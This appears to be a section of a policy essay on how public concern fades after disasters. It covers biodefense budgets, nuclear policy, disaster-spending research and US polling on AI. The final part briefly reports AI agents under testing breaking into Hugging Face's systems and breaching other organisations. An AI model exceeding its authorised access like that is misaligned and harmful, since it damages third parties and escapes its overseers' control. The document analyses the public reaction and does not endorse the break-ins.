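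Parts of a budget can change a lot while the total stays steady. The next table uses Sell and Watson's figures, in millions of current dollars, and adjusts for inflation in the last column. BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, is a federal office that pays companies to take promising drugs and vaccines through late development.

| Programme | 2006 | 2013 | Change after inflation |
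|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to state and local health departments | 823 | 666 | −30% |
| Grants to prepare hospitals | 474 | 377 | −31% |
| Biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health | 1,604 | 1,319 | −29% |
| National stockpile of drugs and supplies | 474 | 549 | 0% |
| BARDA and the programme it replaced | 54 | 415 | more than sixfold rise |

The state grants had been shrinking the longest. The 2014 request was 30% below the 2002 level, which implies that the grants were about $940 million in 2002. Their real value fell by about 45% between 2002 and 2013. At that rate it would halve in about 13 years, whereas the temporary rise in worry about terrorism halved within weeks.

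Hospital grants fell less at first, but the president asked for only $254.5 million in 2014, a cut of almost a third in one year. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) describes these grants as the only federal money for preparing the health system, and says they shrank consistently between 2003 and 2018. Sell and Watson's figures also show a decline, apart from small rises in 2010 and 2013. "Giants on Clay Feet" calls the growth in state laboratory spending after the attacks a "brief surge". Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories had used the money to buy equipment, hire staff and stay open around the clock.

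Research funding fared worse than the total biodefense budget. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the National Institutes of Health that runs most of this research, had $42 million for biodefense in 2001 and $1.6 billion by 2004. Its biodefense budget stayed near that level until 2009, then fell by about a fifth in one year and levelled off. Over the same period, the budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) grew, so the combined funding for developing drugs and vaccines rose slightly before adjusting for inflation. The government had moved some of the money from early research to products closer to use.

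### Why some of the money lasted

Congress designed Project BioShield to last beyond a single year's budget. Companies had little reason to develop a smallpox or anthrax treatment that nobody would buy unless there was an attack. Congress set aside $5.6 billion in a special reserve fund, to be spent over ten years, so that companies could count on a buyer. The government's purchases included 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for $505 million and 200,000 doses of a botulism antitoxin for $415 million.

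A large reserve is also easy to draw on for other purposes. When an $879 million contract for a new anthrax vaccine fell through, nearly all the money went back into the fund. Sell and Watson list transfers out of the fund totalling about $2 billion, more than a third of the original sum. Most went to BARDA, but $304 million went to NIAID, offsetting most of its 2010 budget cut, and $137 million went to pandemic flu. Congress kept the money within health protection, so BioShield may have done as much to sustain other programmes as to buy medicines.

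Companies that sell to the government have a reason to defend these budgets. BIO (2022), the biotechnology industry's trade body, asked Congress for $1.284 billion for BARDA in 2023. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an advocacy group, complained that the president's 2025 request was too low for both BARDA and the stockpile. Stockpiled drugs also expire, so the government has to replace them to keep the same protection.

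Buildings create a similar commitment. By 2008, according to the arms control center, the government had spent or requested about $1.9 billion to improve high-security laboratories and build at least 20 new ones. A laboratory needs staff and maintenance for decades, and closing one wastes the money spent to build it.

NIAID had studied infectious diseases long before 2001 and would have continued without the letters, so it could spend biodefense money on work that scientists wanted for other reasons, such as research on drug-resistant tuberculosis. State health departments also have a continuing mission, and their grants help with floods and flu outbreaks too, but this didn't protect the grants from cuts. They may have been easier to cut because they mostly paid for people and training, and because Congress could expect the states to make up the difference. These explanations fit the figures,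 but nobody assigned contractors or multi-year funds to programmes at random, so it's hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

### Ebola, COVID-19 and the budgets of 2025 and 2026

People who work on epidemics often say that governments go through cycles of "panic and neglect", spending heavily during an outbreak and cutting preparedness afterwards. *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity* describes how this can happen when decision-makers become complacent between outbreaks, and how a successful programme may lose funding because the threat seems to have gone.

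Emergency spending follows the news. In December 2014 Congress provided about $5.4 billion for Ebola, and in March 2020 its first coronavirus law provided $8.3 billion. Later coronavirus laws provided far more. This money was for responding to outbreaks already under way, so most of it was bound to end when they did. The end of emergency money amounts to neglect only if the regular budget for preventing the next outbreak also falls.

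After Ebola, the regular budget mostly survived. In 2017, Watson and Watson expected health security funding to fall by almost $800 million that year. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) implies that actual decreases since 2010 added up to less than $625 million, under 5% of the total. The Trump administration proposed a cut of $1.25 billion for 2018, but Congress rejected much of it and provided about $14.2 billion. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that a House subcommittee chairman praised Congress for increasing money for BioShield and pandemic flu that year and called the next budget request inadequate. So some of the growth in these programmes came before COVID-19.

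After COVID-19, President Biden asked for much more. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) requested $88.2 billion over five years. Congress didn't grant it, even though the pandemic killed more than a million Americans. By the 2025 budget the request was down to $20 billion, according to the *FY 2025 President's Request* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department responsible for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile.

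But the existing budget did not collapse either. ASPR's *FY 2024 President's Request* implies that the agency had about $3.66 billion in regular funding in 2023. The figures in ASPR (2026) add up to $3.63 billion for 2025 and $3.69 billion for 2026. The budget did erode again, because inflation took away about 6% of its value between 2023 and 2025.

The programmes that had lasted after the anthrax letters are now much larger.

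| Programme, in millions of dollars | 2014 (request) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 415 | 1,015 | 1,050 |
| Project BioShield | 250 | 825 | 850 |
| National stockpile | 510 | 980 | 1,000 |

Together they grew by about three-quarters after inflation between the 2014 request and 2025, but ASPR's funding for operations, preparedness and emergency response fell 3% in 2026. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which gives the grants to state health departments, got no increase in the 2026 bill, according to Health Management Associates' *Congress Advances FY 2026 HHS Appropriations Bill*. Sen-Crowe and colleagues found that CDC's preparedness funding had already fallen between 2011 and 2020.

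"Panic and neglect" therefore describes the state and hospital grants fairly well, if a decline over two decades counts as neglect, but it describes medicines and stockpiles poorly, because their budgets rose and stayed up. The phrase also fits the president's requests better than the budgets Congress enacted.

Some officials would call even the present level of funding neglect. A group of federal agencies that plans emergency medicines estimates its needs for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, and ASPR (2026) reports that continuing at the proposed 2026 level would leave half of that unfunded. However, the agencies estimated these needs without considering competing priorities, and some of the agencies would receive the money. An earlier edition of the ASPR report put the shortfall for 2023 to 2027 higher, at $46.4 billion.

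### Whether the money improved safety

In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter in *Science* arguing that biodefense had diverted money from research on other microbes, many of which made far more people ill than anthrax did. Scientists had worried about this from the start. In Miller's *Bioterrorism Research*, the Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow said he was very upset by the focus on bioterrorism, and others feared that the government would waste the money.

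NIAID replied two weeks later in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), arguing mainly that the biodefense money was new. The administration had decided to give about $1.5 billion to some agency, and if NIH had not received it, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have. Meanwhile NIAID's budget for everything else had grown from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005.

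The reply also criticised the letter's method. The microbiologists had counted grants that came through four review panels, but by 2004 thirty panels were reviewing grants on how bacteria work. They had also compared a five-year period with one that was eight months shorter. Some of the diseases they considered neglected, including tuberculosis and salmonella infection, were receiving biodefense money.

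NIAID's own numbers partly support the critics. Research grants outside biodefense peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and were on track to drop to 3,280 in 2005, a fall of about 6%, while biodefense grants rose from 491 to 887. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant while its budget was nearly flat. Relabelling may also explain some of the fall, because NIAID had begun to pay for work on plague and anthrax from the biodefense budget instead of its general funds.

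NIAID has the better evidence on whether biodefense squeezed its other research in particular. That research grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, compared with 50% for non-biodefense research across NIH, and a squeeze should have made it fall behind. The comparison can't rule out a squeeze on all of NIH or on other sciences, which Wilkie claimed was happening in *Biodefense Squeezes US Science Budgets*. NIH's growth outside biodefense did slow from 9.7% in 2003 to 1.8% in 2005, but Congress had just finished a planned doubling of NIH's budget, so a slowdown was likely anyway.

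It is harder to judge whether the spending made anyone safer. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that BioShield had added 11 new products to the national stockpile, but that its success was still much debated. Eric Toner of a biosecurity research center told a 2008 Capitol Hill briefing that hospitals were better prepared than in 2001 and communicated much better with each other and with emergency crews, according to FAS. The hospital grants that paid for such preparation were already shrinking.

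CSBA found signs of significant waste in the rapid growth of biodefense spending after the attacks, but recommended another $1–5 billion a year, mainly for medicines. *Biodefense* (2019), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency, described long-standing problems in detecting and responding to biological threats.

The absence of another deadly anthrax attack doesn't prove that the biodefense spending worked, because such attacks were rare before 2001 as well. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, written when health security spending was almost $13 billion a year, reported that no known study had measured how much the money reduced the chance of bioterrorism, biological warfare or a natural pandemic.

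## Why some laws outlast the concern that produced them

Congress decides biodefense budgets every year, so their supporters have to win the vote each time. A law without an end date stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. A few months of public alarm can therefore produce a law that lasts for decades, if legislators act before the alarm fades.

### How attention becomes law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change as the meeting of three "streams". The Option Space, a blog about AI and international coordination, summarises them as a problem that has become undeniable, a workable solution that experts already have, and a favourable political mood. When all three coincide, a policy window opens briefly. Policy entrepreneurs, the people who have been promoting a solution, try to present it as the answer to the problem.

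Suppose an engineer has spent years trying to interest a council in yearly dam inspections. When a dam bursts, she can give the councillors a finished bill within a week. If she started writing the bill only after the burst and took a year, about a sixteenth of the valley's temporary worry would be left when she finished, because that worry halves every three months.

Birkland's *After Disaster* studies how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents open windows for policy change. These are focusing events, which draw the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time. They tend to help groups that want change, partly because people who pay more attention to an issue judge the existing policy more harshly, according to a course summary from MIT OpenCourseWare.

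Many disasters bring attention without much learning. Hurricanes get plenty of news coverage, yet the United States has had a law on reducing earthquake hazards since 1977 and a programme for wind hazards only since 2004. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's work, the difference comes from experts' influence, because natural disaster policy is a "policy without publics" in which progress depends on specialists. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906 and have long influenced policy in California, while hurricane experts have had little influence. This comparison covers only two hazards, though, and earthquake laws may also have been easier to pass because one large state takes the danger very seriously.

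Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists several conditions for change, including media attention, prominence among much of the public, advocacy groups and existing policy ideas. The Option Space adds a clear cause and aligned political incentives. A law seems most likely when advocates have a proposal ready, everyone can see who or what was to blame, and decision-makers have little to lose by supporting it.

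### A treaty in five months and one that nobody can sign

On April 28, 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that day, but only after Swedish pressure. No treaty required it to warn its neighbours. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance.

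The Option Space gives much of the credit for the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had staff who could draft treaties and the Soviet Union as a member. The fallout's obvious source also helped. It probably mattered as much that a promise to report accidents doesn't require any government to close or rebuild a reactor.

The IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011, but Three Mile Island produced no treaty and Fukushima produced only a non-binding action plan. Three Mile Island harmed no other country. By 2011, the notification convention was already in place, so there was less to fix.

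The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is better evidence that cost matters. Scientists identified the danger in 1974, and chemical companies lobbied against regulation for about ten years. Governments agreed on the treaty two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, but by then the manufacturer DuPont had profitable alternatives to sell.

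These cases can't really test the conditions, because The Option Space derived the conditions from them. With five conditions and a handful of cases, it is easy to find a combination that fits.

COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, yet the treaty it prompted took much longer. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate one, and the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

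The annex is hard to agree on because both sides could lose something valuable. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries would then have no guarantee of receiving vaccines developed from data they shared.

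Negotiators working on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their May 2026 deadline and failed to agree in July. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September meeting, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that in November negotiators were aiming for May 2027, seven years after the pandemic began. Even then, the agreement would have no direct means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part.

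More public fear might not have solved this problem. It could have made governments more willing to compromise, but frightened voters may also want their government to secure vaccines for them first, as rich countries did during the pandemic when they bought a disproportionate share for their own citizens.

### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany closed its last reactors 12 years after the Fukushima accident prompted the decision, and most Germans opposed the closure at the time it happened. An earlier government had already planned to leave nuclear power, but later ones weakened the plan. After Fukushima, Germany settled on an exit by 2022, according to DW's *Atomausstieg trotz Energiekrise* (2023). The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed the law with support from five parties on June 30, 2011, less than four months after the accident.

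Nobody could have asked about that law before the Fukushima accident, so polls on it have no baseline. After Chernobyl, most West Germans wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear power. This evidence is too old to show what Germans thought in early 2011, but it makes it plausible that Fukushima pushed the government to act on a view many voters already held.

The table gives later polls. The first and fourth rows come from Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023), the second from ANS Nuclear Cafe's *German public supports nuclear power* (2023), the third from Kyllmann's *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* (2023), and the last from SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026).

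| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | infratest dimap | 54% backed the exit |
| February 2023 (reported) | Konrad Adenauer Foundation | 29% wanted to end nuclear power, 71% to continue |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 26% wanted to close the last reactors on time, 32% to run them for a limited period, 33% to run them indefinitely |
| April 2023 | infratest dimap | About 33% thought the closure right |
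| March 2026 | SINUS-Institut and YouGov | 40% called the exit right, 53% wrong |

The two infratest dimap polls imply a drop of about 21 points. YouGov's result shows that many people objected to the date more than to the exit. In that poll, 58% accepted that the reactors would close eventually, either on time or after a limited extension.

Support for nuclear power could have recovered because fear had faded or because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce, and the 2026 poll contains signs of both. Only 22% of Germans were very or fairly worried about a serious nuclear accident in Europe, even though 59% thought the war had made one more likely. The poll also found that 52% favoured nuclear power to secure the energy supply.

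Memory of past accidents doesn't explain who still supports Germany's nuclear exit. In 2026, 38% of Germans under 30 called it wrong, compared with 60% of those aged 70 or over. The younger group can't remember Chernobyl, and many of them were small children when Fukushima happened. In the United States, by contrast, older people were more worried about terrorism than younger people.

Germany's nuclear exit survived because the law had already set a closing date, which would stand unless opponents of the exit won a new vote. Operators also plan fuel, staff and inspections around such a date, which makes a late reversal expensive. Even during the energy crisis, Germany extended the operation of its last three reactors by only three and a half months, until April 15, 2023.

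Two weeks later, the Bundestag voted by 551 to 64 against a bill from the far-right AfD to change the nuclear law (Bundestag, 2023). That margin exaggerates support for the exit, because other parties generally refuse to vote for AfD bills, including the conservative CDU/CSU, which also wanted to keep using nuclear power.

### Two referendums in Italy

Italy shows that a law can outlast public concern and still be vulnerable. In November 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl, large majorities voted to repeal several provisions that helped the state build nuclear plants. Governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had closed the remaining plants by 1990, although the referendum did not require any reactor to close.

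In 2009, a new Italian government passed a law to bring nuclear power back. Opponents collected signatures for another referendum, and the Constitutional Court approved the question in January 2011, two months before Fukushima. When the accident happened, they already had a proposal and a date for the vote. In June, about 94% of voters rejected the nuclear plans.

Turnout was about 55%, above the 50% needed for a valid result. The same ballot included questions about water services and the prime minister's right to miss court hearings, which may have brought out some of those voters. So Fukushima probably helped, but the vote doesn't show that the accident alone was enough.

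### Why politicians get little credit for prevention

Politicians who want to prevent disasters also need a reason to spend money before one happens. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters give them that reason. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. Their regressions removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican would not distort the result.

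Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), compared with +0.454 for relief on the same scale. Even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about +0.07, is far below the estimate for relief.

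Spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million:

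$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 per dollar

Adding the savings in later cycles, with 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear on the projects, roughly doubles this to $15.

The $15 estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of the 0.105% estimate was 0.042, which gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27 if the rest of the calculation is right. The calculation also applies the percentage reduction to damage in the whole country, although about two-thirds of the county records showed no preparedness spending in the three years before an election, and a 1% increase on zero adds no protection. If places with some spending suffered half of the damage, the estimate would fall to about $7.50. Healy and Malhotra also point out that the next project may be worth less than the average one, because governments probably fund the most urgent projects first.

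Their result on voters has a different weakness, because it may reflect a preference for cheques over public projects, whether those projects come before or after a disaster. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending was also collective, with only 0.4% going to individuals.

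Disaster relief doesn't always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Many voters probably remembered the slow rescue better than the later payments.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research by Bechtel and Mannino, who asked people about their preferences directly and found that those with more experience of natural disasters were no more willing to back preparedness spending. They suggest that opponents lack information about its advantages over relief. That explanation is more hopeful than Healy and Malhotra's result, because governments can supply information without waiting for a disaster. But it is easier for people to tell a researcher that they support flood defences than to change their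 vote over them.

Visible protection may be an exception. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security, which passengers notice every time they fly. They also describe Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than elsewhere. The government didn't choose the counties at random, so the money may not be the reason for the difference.

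### How long concern has to last

If lawmakers need a certain level of public support to act, the half-life formula gives the time they have:

time available = h × log₂(T ÷ (S − B − L))

S is the support they need. As before, h is the half-life, T is the temporary rise, B is the baseline and L is the lasting shift. In the valley, the half-life is three months and the temporary rise is 20 points, so a council that needs 45% of residents to be worried has 3 × log₂(20 ÷ 5) = 6 months to act. Doubling the temporary rise to 40 points adds only one half-life, or three months, and having a bill ready could easily save more time than that.

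| Event and measure | Time to adoption | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, German nuclear exit | Under 4 months | No repeal before the closing date |
| Chernobyl, notification convention | 5 months | Governments that report accidents |
| Katrina, flood-control bonds in California | 14 months | Construction and upkeep |
| COVID-19, WHO Pandemic Agreement | About 5 years | An annex, signatures, ratification and compliance |

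Concern that lasts a few months can be enough for the first two kinds of law, but flood defences need support for much longer. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded a project to improve the city's levees. The work was due to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina hit.

Katrina's effect on priorities seems to have been brief. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The second poll counted only first choices, which probably makes the drop look larger than it was but is unlikely to explain all of it.

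Borrowing can reduce the need for lasting concern. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" even before Katrina. In November 2006, the year after the hurricane, 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Bonds let voters authorise years of construction at once, so legislators don't have to find a new majority for the money each year, though the levees still have to be maintained afterwards.

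A law can go unenforced even if nobody repeals it. A rule that requires yearly dam inspections achieves little if a later council stops paying the inspectors, and few residents would notice until a dam failed. Preparedness programmes are also easy to cancel. The Bush administration ended Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

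An end date can make a law easier to accept, as with COVID-19 restrictions, but the law then needs support again to continue. If a law on dam inspections expires after five years, its supporters have to get it renewed after most of the valley's temporary worry has gone.

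## What the polls show after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that agents it had been testing were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

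These break-ins did little harm that ordinary people could see, so they resemble near misses more than disasters. Pollsters asked Americans about AI dozens of times that year, but rarely asked the same question both before and after July.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

The Reuters/Ipsos figures in the table come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The last two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

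| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and endanger humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| The government should not use AI to pick targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |
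| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | "little changed", March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (YouGov, liberals) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Worried about AI ending humanity (YouGov, conservatives) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

In September, 39% called AI's effect negative, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, a difference of less than about 4 points between them could plausibly be due to chance. August is also a poor baseline because the break-ins were already public, so its figure would include any turn against AI they caused in July.

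The question about AI getting out of control is more useful because it was asked once before all the incidents and once after them. Perceived risk seems to have hardly changed in 14 months. However, respondents were asked only whether AI "could" get out of control, so someone who thought so in 2025 and became much more certain in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

Perceived risk could also have jumped in July and fallen back before anyone measured it. Suppose the news about OpenAI's agents raised it by 10 points on July 20, and the rise had a half-life of three weeks, as worry about terrorism may have had in 2001. Less than 1 of those 10 points would have been left 11 weeks later, when the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on October 5. So the poll is evidence against a large shift that lasted until October, but it can't rule out a large, brief rise.

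YouGov's results look more dramatic, but its two readings are about three years apart, and worry didn't rise steadily between them. Only 36% of adults surveyed in late 2024 were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. That is lower than the 2023 figure for either liberals or conservatives. Most of the later rise could have come in 2025, before anyone had heard of the break-ins.

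Concern didn't rise among conservatives, as it would have if an event had frightened everybody equally. Liberals may have become more worried partly because Donald Trump, who became president again in January 2025, strongly supports fast AI development. They may also give more weight to expert warnings. In September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But in a Politico poll covered by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the same share on each side, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

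### Whether concern faded in October

The October polls are a weak test of whether concern faded, because most of them asked new questions. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 9–13 found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society. Comparing this with the Reuters/Ipsos poll from three weeks earlier, in September, can't show whether opinion moved, because about half of the September respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll picked a side. The negative share rose 18 points, from 39% to 57%, if all respondents are counted, but fell 20 points, from 78% (39 ÷ 50) to 58% (57 ÷ 99), if only those who picked a side are counted.

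The same problem affects polls on the speed of AI development. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). In October, 64% thought so in an AP-NORC poll (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The 7-point difference could easily be due to the polls having different pollsters and samples.

The most closely matched poll questions are about regulation. In June and July, 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 22% thought it had done about the right amount, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the October poll covered by The Pulse of NH, two-thirds thought the federal government wasn't doing enough and 22% thought it was doing about the right amount. The wording wasn't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it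 suggests that support for preparedness neither rose much after the break-ins nor faded in the autumn.

Other October polls found similar levels of support. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly 7 in 10 likely voters in Georgia, including 61% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI.

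Support barely rose after the incidents, so the fact that it hadn't fallen by October isn't evidence of an unusually long-lasting effect. Pollsters will need to ask the same questions again in 2027 and later, preferably in months when AI isn't in the headlines, to find out whether the incidents caused a lasting shift.

### Concern that was there before July

Most American voters wanted to slow AI down long before the break-ins. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of voters preferred to slow its development and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% that it would be bad. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered more choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for slowing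 down was already so high before the incidents that it had little room to grow.

Some attitudes toward AI were also getting worse before July. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). A researcher who compared April 2025 with October 2026 could easily mistake that rise for an effect of the break-ins.

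The date on a news story can cause the same mistake. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that Americans had become more worried about AI. The report came out on August 18, a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, but Pew Research Center had done the interviews before the disclosure, between June 22 and 28. The same caution applies to Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Two worries about AI were in its top ten, and 51.9% of people were afraid that AI would harm the political process. The interviews took place from April 7 to 21, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI was also new to the list because the researchers had never asked about it separately before.

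Before the incidents, few voters considered AI a top issue, even among those who expected it to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from the start of June. Of these, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of the whole sample ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and left AI out of their top two, which is about the share we would see if the two answers were unrelated (0.27 × 0.94 ≈ 0.25). Expecting extinction apparently made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a political priority. Some may not have meant the answer literally, or may have thought that voting couldn't help.

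### What else happened that autumn

In early September, a researcher publicly quit Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Heads of the leading companies then called for a slowdown. By September 20, 69% of Americans had told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed that news. Candidates campaigning for the November 3 elections were also arguing about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

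Politico's pollster interviewed people from September 13 to 15, just after those warnings, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Without an earlier result for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that came from the warnings, the break-ins or older beliefs. Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news.

Separating the causes may not always make sense, because some of the warnings may have been reactions to the break-ins. If so, their effect on opinion is part of the break-ins' effect, much as the march in Paris was part of the effect of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The elections and data centres are different, because both would have been in the news anyway.

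Public opinion can move quickly without a safety incident, as it did on data centres. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 39%, well within sampling error. Growing opposition to data centres therefore hadn't made people gloomier about AI as a whole by July, though it may have done so later in the campaign.

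### A panel that stopped one day too early

An unexpected-event study could have measured the first reaction if a survey about AI had been under way when the news broke. The Annenberg panel came close. It interviewed 1,241 people in February or March and again in the summer, with half of the summer interviews between July 7 and 19. A few people answered after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until July 20, the day after the last interview. Anyone who had heard about the break-in before their interview would have had little reason to see it as a story about AI escaping control.

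The panel is still the best baseline for a later study. Researchers could interview the same people again and compare those who had heard of the break-ins with those who hadn't. People who follow AI news probably already differed from the others, but researchers could use the two earlier interviews to adjust for that.

A third interview with this panel might well miss an effect as small as the 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos polls. The 95% confidence interval for the change in people's own answers about AI's effect on the country was about 3.7 points either way. With the same precision, a third interview would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5 points.

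An experiment would avoid the problem that people who follow the news may differ from those who don't. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample about the break-ins, give the other half an unrelated story, and ask both groups the same questions right away and again a few months later. The effect would probably be smallest among people who already knew about the break-ins.

Engagious (2026), a research firm that tests political messages, came close to this by accident. It was testing arguments for six AI policies in two rounds when the full extent of the Hugging Face incident came to light, and it added the incident to the second script. But it also rewrote the messages between rounds, so we can't attribute a difference in results to the incident alone. More usefully, the firm found in the first round that people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic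 risks from AI. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, which fits the split in YouGov's figures.

### The debate about warning shots

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident that alarms the public or governments enough to make them act before a much worse one happens. If a warning shot is likely to produce strict laws, campaigners might do best to write the laws now and wait, but otherwise they need to win support without one.

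On one view, an incident leads to action only under certain conditions. The Option Space lists several, including a clear cause, a workable solution that experts already have, and political incentives that favour action. The cause of the break-ins was clear once OpenAI had identified its agents. Solutions had also been proposed, including the independent safety standards that most Americans favoured. The political incentives to act were weaker. President Trump argued that limits on AI would let China get ahead, and Congress was due to be away from Washington until after the elections.

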